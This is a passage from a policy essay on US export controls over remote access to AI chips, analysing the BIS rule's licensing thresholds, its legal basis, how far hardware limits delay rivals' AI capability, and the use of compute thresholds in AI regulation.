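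The supplier has to find out about the data centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag to resolve before it ships. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts this more strongly, saying that the law will presume suppliers know of a prohibited use. A data centre that keeps its customer list confidential may therefore be unable to buy chips, even if it has no Chinese customers.

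Section 744.24 also covers indirect access, so it can apply even when the company that signs the contract is not itself restricted. Suppose the Berlin software firm from the opening example rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a restricted company in Shenzhen. According to Katten, the rule covers customers who train or provide models for such companies.

### When a change of use counts as a transfer

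Most export licences concern a shipment, but the new rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. It relies on the term "transfer (in-country)", which the export regulations define as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. The usual example is a buyer who resells a machine to someone else in that country. BIS now applies the term to a data centre that keeps its chips but begins to provide restricted companies with more than the permitted amount of compute, so the operator needs a licence for that change.

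WilmerHale explains that this condition applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, with no exception for operators headquartered in the United States. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that such a change will later require a licence. Export law normally exempts foreign-made products if American parts make up only a small share of their value, but a person who knows of the prohibited use can't rely on this exemption. The condition therefore applies to a chip for as long as it is in use.

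Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with significant compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which arrangements qualify for this period. WilmerHale raises the more basic problem that BIS does not identify the prohibition these licences would lift. If a tenant carries on as before, there is no shipment and no change of use.

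The threatened penalty may get around that problem, because BIS can deny an operator more American chips even if its existing contract breaks no rule. This would matter little to an operator that doesn't plan to buy more Nvidia chips, but most large operators will want the next generation.

The rules exempt one kind of use. A data centre may provide any amount of compute to a restricted company if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems to rank, filter or suggest products and posts. The system must be designed and used exclusively for this, and it cannot generate new content. BIS exempts these systems because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

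### One data centre, four answers

Suppose a Japanese company has 10,000 H100s in a data centre near Osaka. One of its tenants is a retailer headquartered in Guangzhou. The table shows how section 744.24 would apply as the retailer's plans change.

| What the retailer does | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a language model on 700 chips | 11.1 million | No |
| Trains the same model on 800 chips | 12.7 million | Yes |
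| Uses 3,000 chips, only to rank products for shoppers | 47.5 million | No, if reported to BIS |
| Also runs a model on those 3,000 chips that writes product descriptions | 47.5 million | Yes |

An inspector visiting the building would find the same chips in the same racks each time, owned by the same Japanese company. If a retailer from Seoul took over the contract, the operator would not need a licence in any of the four cases, provided the retailer was not working for a restricted company.

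The operator can tell the first case from the second by its bills. The third and fourth are harder to tell apart because ranking systems often use the same kind of model as chatbots, so the operator may have to rely on the retailer to say what its model produces. The definition also requires exclusive use, so a retailer that used 2,990 chips to rank products and the other ten to write descriptions would probably lose the exemption for the whole cluster.

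A large cluster for a restricted company generally needs a licence whatever it computes, so the operator would need one even if the retailer used 800 chips to look for cancer drugs. Purpose matters only when BIS decides on the application or if the tenant claims to be running a recommender system.

### Which countries need a licence for every shipment

The same rule also restricts chips by location. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will divert them. If the Osaka data centre were in Johor, suppliers would need a licence to send its Japanese owner more chips, even if all its tenants were Malaysian hospitals.

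The licence requirement does not apply to recipients headquartered in the United States or with an American ultimate parent, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company can thus expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. This advantage may not last, because the president has talked about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear what will come of this.

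Lawyers' accounts differ on whether there is a sixth country. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS's summary of the rule lists only five countries, as does Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published two days after Holland & Knight's account.

The likely explanation is that suppliers to the Emirates need a licence under a different provision. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries. One is the group that BIS associates with missile proliferation, which includes the Emirates. Mondaq noted in 2025 that suppliers already needed licences for most of the Middle East. If this is right, five countries are newly restricted, while suppliers to the Emirates need a licence much as they did under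 the 2023 rule.

BIS has also warned other governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. When it reviews an application for one of the five countries, it will consider how effective that country's own export controls are and how well its officials work with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chances of getting chips will therefore depend partly on what its government does.

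Shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. These figures would help Malaysian officials notice missing chips, but alone they would not show who rents the remaining ones.

### Did BIS have the authority?

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to claim in the new rule that it can also regulate a service that companies outside the United States provide to other foreigners. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 advice. It also seems inconsistent with BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, which the agency would not obviously need if it already had this power.

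BIS can answer some of this. Formally, section 744.24 regulates what happens to hardware, and the regulations already counted a change of end use as a transfer. An agency may also support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it has. Its case is strongest for new shipments, because the government has long made exports conditional on what the buyer will do with the goods, as it did with the Cray supercomputers. It is weaker for a data centre that lawfully imported its chips years ago and has now signed a larger contract with a Chinese tenant. It is weakest for existing tenants who have changed nothing but are covered by the 90-day provision.

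A court may take a long time to settle this, if it ever does. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the statute that normally governs judicial review of agencies, although a company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers. Companies that depend on export licences also have good reason not to sue the agency that grants them.

The government was apparently divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually attribute their own rules to others, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

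BIS also holds that the older headquarters rule already required a licence for chips bound for some of these data centres. On its reading, a licence was necessary if a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it used more than half of the data centre's total compute. BIS says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

This older test depends on the tenant's share of a data centre's compute, while the new one depends on the amount the tenant uses, so they can give opposite answers. A Chinese tenant using 600 of the H100s in a data centre with 1,000 has about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but it is the primary user. A tenant with 10,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000 is far above the new threshold but uses only a tenth of the compute. Operators with small data centres therefore can't assume they are safe just because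 they stay under 12 million TPP.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "contestable". *BIS Buys a New Toaster* goes further, objecting that BIS is in effect making the ban retroactive, which will probably surprise many companies in China and South-East Asia. Other lawyers had also understood the old rules not to prohibit renting. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) states that Chinese companies had been able to rent capacity in third countries, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney write that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" it.

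A few months earlier, on 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the headquarters test still applied everywhere, despite the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes that guidance as concerning foreign subsidiaries of companies in the restricted countries, so it would have been little help to a Malaysian company renting chips to an unrelated Chinese customer.

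BIS's reading is possible, since a data centre built mainly for one Chinese customer can fairly be described as "for" that customer. But if the reading had been obvious, BIS would have had less reason to ask cloud companies about the gap in 2023 or to support a new law. Whatever a court would decide, companies that relied on the old advice now have to choose between reporting themselves and hoping BIS does not pursue them. An agency that can reinterpret an old rule this way has influence over companies' past contracts as well as their future ones.

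### Whether it is enough to check the customer

The rule fits the argument from leakage well, because controls that had already expanded from a chip's destination to its owner now also cover who uses it over a network. BIS says the rule is needed to stop companies from evading the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access like a physical diversion of chips, so how an operator makes compute available after delivery matters as well as where the hardware goes.

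Companies that rented chips were mostly doing something BIS had told them was outside its regulations, so "evasion" is not quite the right word for what BIS was stopping. BIS also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, so officials added one kind of supervision while giving up others, which is not quite the steady expansion we would expect if the argument were right.

There is also a good argument that the rule supports separation, because an operator can apply the main threshold without reading any code or looking at any data. It needs to know who controls the tenant and how many chips the tenant uses, and it can learn both from contracts, company registers and bills. The trigger for a licence depends even less on purpose than the policy statement of 2025, which required suppliers to consider weapons and military intelligence. If a restricted company rents in its own name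 and does not claim the exemption, the operator can comply while knowing almost nothing about the work.

Ownership records are not enough when someone else rents on the company's behalf. The Berlin firm's records show that it is German, but not that it is training a model for a company in Shenzhen. The operator has to ask what the job is and who will get the result. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects suppliers and operators to need more information about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity, and warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to it. BIS could drop indirect access from the rule, but Chinese companies could then rent through foreign partners.

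The exemption for recommender systems causes a similar difficulty, because an operator that wants to be sure the exemption applies has to know what the tenant's models produce. BIS could remove the exemption and base the rule only on customers and quantities. Every large Chinese retailer or social media company that ranks products or posts on American chips abroad would then have to rent those chips from a licensed operator.

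Checking customers also cannot replace control of location. A data centre may answer truthfully about all its tenants and still lose chips to a smuggler, which is presumably why BIS added the five countries to the rule. BIS still needs the older controls in addition to the customer check.

It seems possible to restrict rented compute without inspecting what tenants run on it, at least when they are open about who they are. It is harder to claim that such a restriction keeps the government out of their affairs. The Japanese owner and the Guangzhou retailer in the example are both foreign, and the chips may have been in Osaka for years, yet the two parties need an American official's permission to enlarge their contract. The only standard in the rule is that the official will review each case individually. The licences may also bring back the questions that the threshold avoids. If BIS attaches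 conditions like those on H200 sales to China, the operator in Osaka will have to find out much more about its tenant than who owns it.

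## How much capability a hardware limit withholds

Under the November 2026 rule, a restricted company can rent about 750 H100s from a data centre before the operator needs a licence. That number stays fixed until BIS changes it, but every year developers learn to train better models on the same chips, and some capabilities never needed many chips. The capability claim therefore depends on how far a developer with few chips falls behind its rivals, and for how long.

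### Compute, efficiency and capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two steps by which investment becomes model performance. The price performance of hardware determines how many operations a given sum buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how well a model trained with those operations performs. Both improve over time. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set of photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

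Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that developers who keep spending the same amount reach higher levels than before. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to find each new capability first, and others reach it later, when the leaders have usually advanced further.

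The value of a delay depends on what the government wants. If it wants to stay ahead of a rival, a steady lead may be enough, especially in contests where a slightly better model wins. If it wants to keep everyone else from gaining a particular capability, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, the leaders' later progress doesn't make up for others gaining it, unless the leaders use that progress to build defences in time. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders lose their advantage in tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has helped little since.

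### A simple model of the delay

Researchers often use a measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. A method that halves the computation needed for a given model counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

As an illustration, suppose two developers use equally good software, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of G each year. One is held to a fraction f of the other's chips. It reaches the leader's present level once growth has made up the missing factor of 1/f, so the delay d satisfies G^d = 1/f. Taking logarithms gives the delay in years:

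d = ln(1/f) / ln(G)

G would be 3 if efficiency tripled every year and neither developer added chips. It would be 9 if their chip stocks also tripled every year, and 18 if efficiency then rose sixfold instead of threefold.

| Share of the leader's compute | Delay at G = 3 | Delay at G = 9 | Delay at G = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 1/10 | 2.1 years | 1.05 years | 0.8 years |
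| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so cutting a rival from a tenth of the leader's compute to a hundredth only doubles the delay. The same export rule also delays a rival less in years when the whole field is progressing quickly.

The model assumes that capability depends only on effective training compute, that the weaker developer copies nothing from the leader, and that f stays the same. The last assumption understates how far a developer under a fixed limit falls behind. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips as growing at "impressive rates", while the thresholds in an export rule stay fixed until officials change them. Suppose efficiency triples every year for both developers, and the leader's compute also triples while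 the other developer's stays the same. If the other developer starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, it is about a year behind at first, and the lag grows by six months every year.

### How fast efficiency improves

These results depend more on the rate of efficiency growth than on anything else in the model, and nobody knows that rate well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, collects estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year, though several later estimates are higher. The table applies these estimates to a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, assuming that neither side adds chips.

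| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range | Delay | Delay across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× | 1.3 years | 0.6 years to never |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× | 1.05 years | 0.6 to 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 1 year | 0.6 to 3.3 years |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 0.8 years | 0.4 to 3.3 years |

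In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on the models' scores on 38 tests. To separate efficiency from compute, they had to know how much a model improves when its developer adds compute and changes nothing else. They had enough data on just three families of models, all from Meta. Data from two of the families implied that efficiency grew 4- or 5-fold a year, while data from the third implied 20-fold, and they could not explain the difference.

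Their scale can also be used to estimate how much capability a compute shortage withholds at a single moment. On my reading of their averages, a tenfold difference in training compute corresponds to about 0.39 units of capability, roughly 70 per cent of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

 The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the leader's advantage at that rate comes to around eight months.

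The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several test scores, the paper tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach it. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of nearly 60. The paper's own forecast was a factor of 20 a year.

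A critic commenting on the post argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had inflated the result because their developers had used compute wastefully. The author reran the analysis without them, which lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's other objection, that the rates for individual scores ran from about 2 to nearly 30,000 times a year, is harder to answer, because that range suggests the method is very sensitive to a few models. Even so, the critic forecast a fall of about 13 times for the next year, not far from the author's forecast.

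MIRI's figure measures the rate of catching up, which is easier than leading because a follower knows that the result is possible and can often learn from the leader's model. That rate is the relevant one for a developer under a hardware limit, but it applies only if another developer has already achieved the result.

Followers may not get the full benefit of better software, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements also work better at larger scales, a developer with few chips gains less from each, and the delay is longer than the simple model's estimate. But the experiment used tiny models, and Epoch AI thinks much of the progress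 comes from better training data, which may help small developers just as much.

### What 750 H100s can train

If 750 H100s run at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they perform 750 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^17, operations a second. At that rate they would perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 390 days.

The next table compares this with Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates of training compute. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

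| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 2.2 years |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | 7 years |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | 164 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 226 days |

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a fifth of GPT-4's compute and got a much better model. A tenant just under the licensing threshold could in principle repeat that run in under six months. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the gap is so large that a moderate error would not change the conclusion. The limit keeps such a tenant from copying the largest training runs in a reasonable time, but still allows it to train a model that would have led the world in early 2025.

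These times are for one successful training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and making training data, so a company with only 750 chips would need much longer to develop V3.2 from scratch than to train it from a finished recipe.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

American developers have built every model at the top of the index since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

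Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The lags in months and points do not quite match, because Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, so the lag in months depends a good deal on the date of the comparison.

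*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the gap in hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that the models have to break into. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

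Later tests were less favourable to the open models. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version of GLM six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

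The true gap may be wider than public tests suggest, because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores.

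That factor of two matters a lot when the delay model is applied to real data. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute, yet it scored just below OpenAI's o3, which had come out seven and a half months earlier. For the delay to be that short, G would have to be about 80, which is higher than nearly anyone's estimate. If the real lag were twice as long, a G of 9 would be enough. So either public tests overstate DeepSeek's capability, or DeepSeek had help that the delay model leaves out, or both.

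### Why the lag does not show what the controls achieved

A seven-month gap could have several explanations. American companies started earlier and have more money. Without the controls, Chinese companies might still have trailed by seven months, or they might be ahead by now. Smuggled and rented chips reduce the effect of the controls, while access to American models and published research shortens the lag with or without them. The average also covers a period in which the US government changed the rules several times, so it does not measure the effect of any one policy.

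Developers' statements suggest that hardware limits have some effect. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having used less training compute than the leading closed models. A company has reasons to blame its shortcomings on a foreign government, but DeepSeek's reputation for needing few chips makes these remarks somewhat more credible.

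Chinese factories had not closed the gap by 2025. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, though he had an interest in showing that the controls worked. That output is small compared with the world stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but substantial compared with the roughly 5 per cent of that stock that Chinese companies own. If Chinese output grows quickly, f will rise even if no more American chips reach China.

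Research on the controls has not settled the question either. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that they raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China, which may have increased the appeal of models that companies can run and adapt themselves. The argument rests on the order of events, not on a comparison with similar companies that faced no controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. It also cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies study that found no harm to innovation at thirty firms, but that finding does not show whether Chinese laboratories lost capability.

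Evidence that Chinese engineers became efficient is not enough to support the Brookings argument, because American engineers can apply the same methods to more chips. Scarcity would speed up Chinese progress overall only if it led to discoveries that outweighed the missing compute and that American companies could not simply copy. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so the second condition looks doubtful.

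DeepSeek is also a weaker example of success without good chips than people often suppose. It trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia's H800s, powerful chips that the 2022 rule failed to cover. These models show what good engineers could do under a rule with a large gap, but they are weaker evidence of what engineers could do under the stricter 2023 rule.

### Capability that arrives without the chips

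Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use its capability without training the model themselves. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has, and that nobody can recall copies held abroad. American companies also publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

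Running such a model takes little hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. A government would have to control gaming computers to keep those capabilities from individuals. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated corporate attack, using 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

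Customers can also pay to use a foreign company's model over the internet. They get the capability without the chips or the weights, and the company can watch for misuse and close the account. Customers can lose this access more easily than they could lose a downloaded copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July 2026.

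A developer that pays for access to a model can gain a more permanent capability through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's outputs. This takes much less computation than training the existing model did. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

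Distillation violates the delay model's assumption that the follower copies nothing, and could account for part of DeepSeek's surprisingly short lag. No chip rule covers it, because the forbidden step is querying a chatbot. To stop it, the company that owns the chatbot has to identify suspicious customers and examine their queries.

The limits of distillation are less clear. A student model cannot be trained until its teacher exists, so distillation is much better suited to following the leading models than to overtaking them. It may also copy some skills badly. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. That would make sense if American models refuse to demonstrate such attacks, because a student would then have few examples to learn from.

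Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. A single H100 could do that in three days. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but they warn that biological tools like AlphaFold could help someone develop a weapon. A limit on large clusters would not affect such tools.

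### Why the number of chips still matters

Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, and it expects any single point of control to fail. It says that smugglers get around the controls, better algorithms reduce the amount of hardware needed, and countries increasingly compete over how widely their companies and citizens use AI, often with smaller models.

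The third of these arguments can also support the opposite conclusion. If wide use matters most, a country needs enough chips to run models for everyone who wants to use them. By the usual rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models uses 22 billion parameters per token, so 100 million tokens take about 4.4 × 10^18 operations. Assuming an H100 runs at a tenth of its peak speed, that is about 12 hours of work for one chip. Serving 10,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million people would occupy more than 5,000 chips around the clock. A chip shortage would therefore constrain a national service while hardly affecting a single hacker.

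More computation can also make a finished model more capable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on tests by Lyptus Research that rated hacking tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of about three hours when limited to two million tokens, and tasks of ten and a half hours when allowed ten million. If developers keep getting gains like this, two countries with the same downloaded weights could have quite different capabilities, because one has the computing power to let its copies think for longer and to run more of them at once.

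Finding more efficient algorithms may itself require chips. A commenter in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, an older online discussion, argued that researchers find better algorithms through a lot of trial and error, much of which they would not have attempted if compute had been more expensive. On this view, Chatham House is wrong to treat algorithms as a substitute for hardware, because a country short of chips will also make fewer discoveries. The commenter accepted that hardware restrictions would not be enough in the long run. Published papers and departing employees spread discoveries to people who could not have paid for the experiments.

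A hardware limit can probably keep a rival months behind at the frontier, and perhaps a year or two if efficiency improves slowly and few chips get past the controls. It can also restrict how many people a country serves and how many copies of a model it runs. It does little to stop a small group from using last year's capabilities, and it has no effect on a small specialised model. Nobody has measured how much of the present lag the controls cause, so even the estimate for the frontier rests more on the delay model than on observation.

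Chatham House would keep export controls but add compute thresholds for training, identity checks for cloud customers, and restrictions on who can query a model, which queries they can run, and at what scale. It argues that an adversary would find it much harder to get around all of these at once. Most of the additions concern people and their work, so Chatham House is responding to the weakness of hardware limits by supervising use more closely.

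## Telling one use of a computer from another

Supervising how people use chips requires being able to tell one computing job from another. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference, Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that attempts to do this end in spying on the machine and its owner.

Doctorow thinks lawmakers misjudge computers by treating them like other complicated machines. Lawmakers can ban hands-free phones in cars because a car without a phone is still a car, and such cases have taught them that they can remove a feature from a complicated machine without ruining it. Nobody asks them to redesign the wheel to stop bank robbers from driving away, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Doctorow argues that computers look complicated but are as general as wheels. Nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every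 program except the unwanted ones, so to make "a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets", the manufacturer has to add software that watches for spreadsheets and stops them, which he said results in "a fully functional computer with spyware on it".

Doctorow's evidence came from copyright. Sony sold 6 million audio CDs that secretly installed software on customers' computers. The software blocked programs that tried to read the music files and hid itself from the owner. Publishers who encrypted films and songs found that they also had to stop customers from saving the decrypted copy, finding the key, and telling others how to find it. Governments passed laws to help them, but copying still became easier. Doctorow admitted that some programs would alarm him too, but he expected bans on them to fail in the same way and to leave people with machines that someone else controls.

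### What Rice's theorem rules out

Doctorow offered examples but no proof. The closest mathematical result is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, meaning the output it gives for each input, rather than how its code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

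Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the recipe for a nerve agent. Take any other program, P, and write a new one that runs P silently and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe if and only if P stops, so the checker's answer also reveals whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so such a checker cannot exist.

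A regulator still has plenty of options. A virus scanner is useful even though it misses some viruses, and a regulator can likewise accept some errors or send doubtful cases to a human. The theorem also doesn't apply to the amount of computation. To find out whether a job takes more than 10^26 operations, an operator can run it, count the operations, and stop at the limit. A regulator could also permit only programs on an approved list, since comparing a file with a list is easy. But then somebody has to approve every program, and the computer becomes the locked machine that Doctorow objected to.

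The theorem therefore supports Doctorow's argument less than it first seems to. Experiments are needed to show how much a regulator can learn from imperfect tests and how closely it has to look.

### Leaving small machines alone

The main reply to Doctorow is to regulate the quantity of computing, and only at industrial scale. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing, and all computing unrelated to AI, from any controls. Doctorow was worried about personal computers, games consoles and hearing aids. Under this recommendation, their owners could run whatever they liked, and only customers with very large numbers of AI chips would be regulated.

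Exempting consumer computers is safe only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. In the MIRI paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope these computers can stay exempt, unless advanced models have already spread or better algorithms have made dangerous work possible with little hardware. One of their plans would ban some research on algorithms to prevent such improvements. The measures they list for this include tracking important researchers and monitoring their computers. Governments might therefore have to watch a small group of people very closely in order to leave ordinary people's computers alone.

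### How compute thresholds work

A compute threshold is a quantity of training computation above which a developer has legal duties. Developers can estimate the size of a training run with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Running the model takes two of the six operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the count includes only those.

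Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the 10^26 in US state laws such as California's. Meta could have stayed below the European threshold by training the same model on about 4 trillion tokens, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach California's.

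Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. California requires developers of models above its threshold to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million have further duties.

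Applying such a threshold doesn't require knowing what the model is for, but the figures come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the US government had set up an independent technical way to check them.

### Is size a good guide to risk?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. At the time, Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research laboratory of Cohere, which develops language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them. The laboratory's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, suggests thresholds that change over time, additional tests to identify which models deserve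 scrutiny, and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk but think Hooker misunderstands its function. They want thresholds to serve as a first filter. Regulators would look more closely at models above the threshold, then use tests of those models to decide what developers must do. They argue that a filter is most useful before training, when better measures, such as a model's capabilities, are unavailable. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and a cloud company can check the figure without learning trade secrets. A high threshold also spares small companies, since large training runs are expensive.

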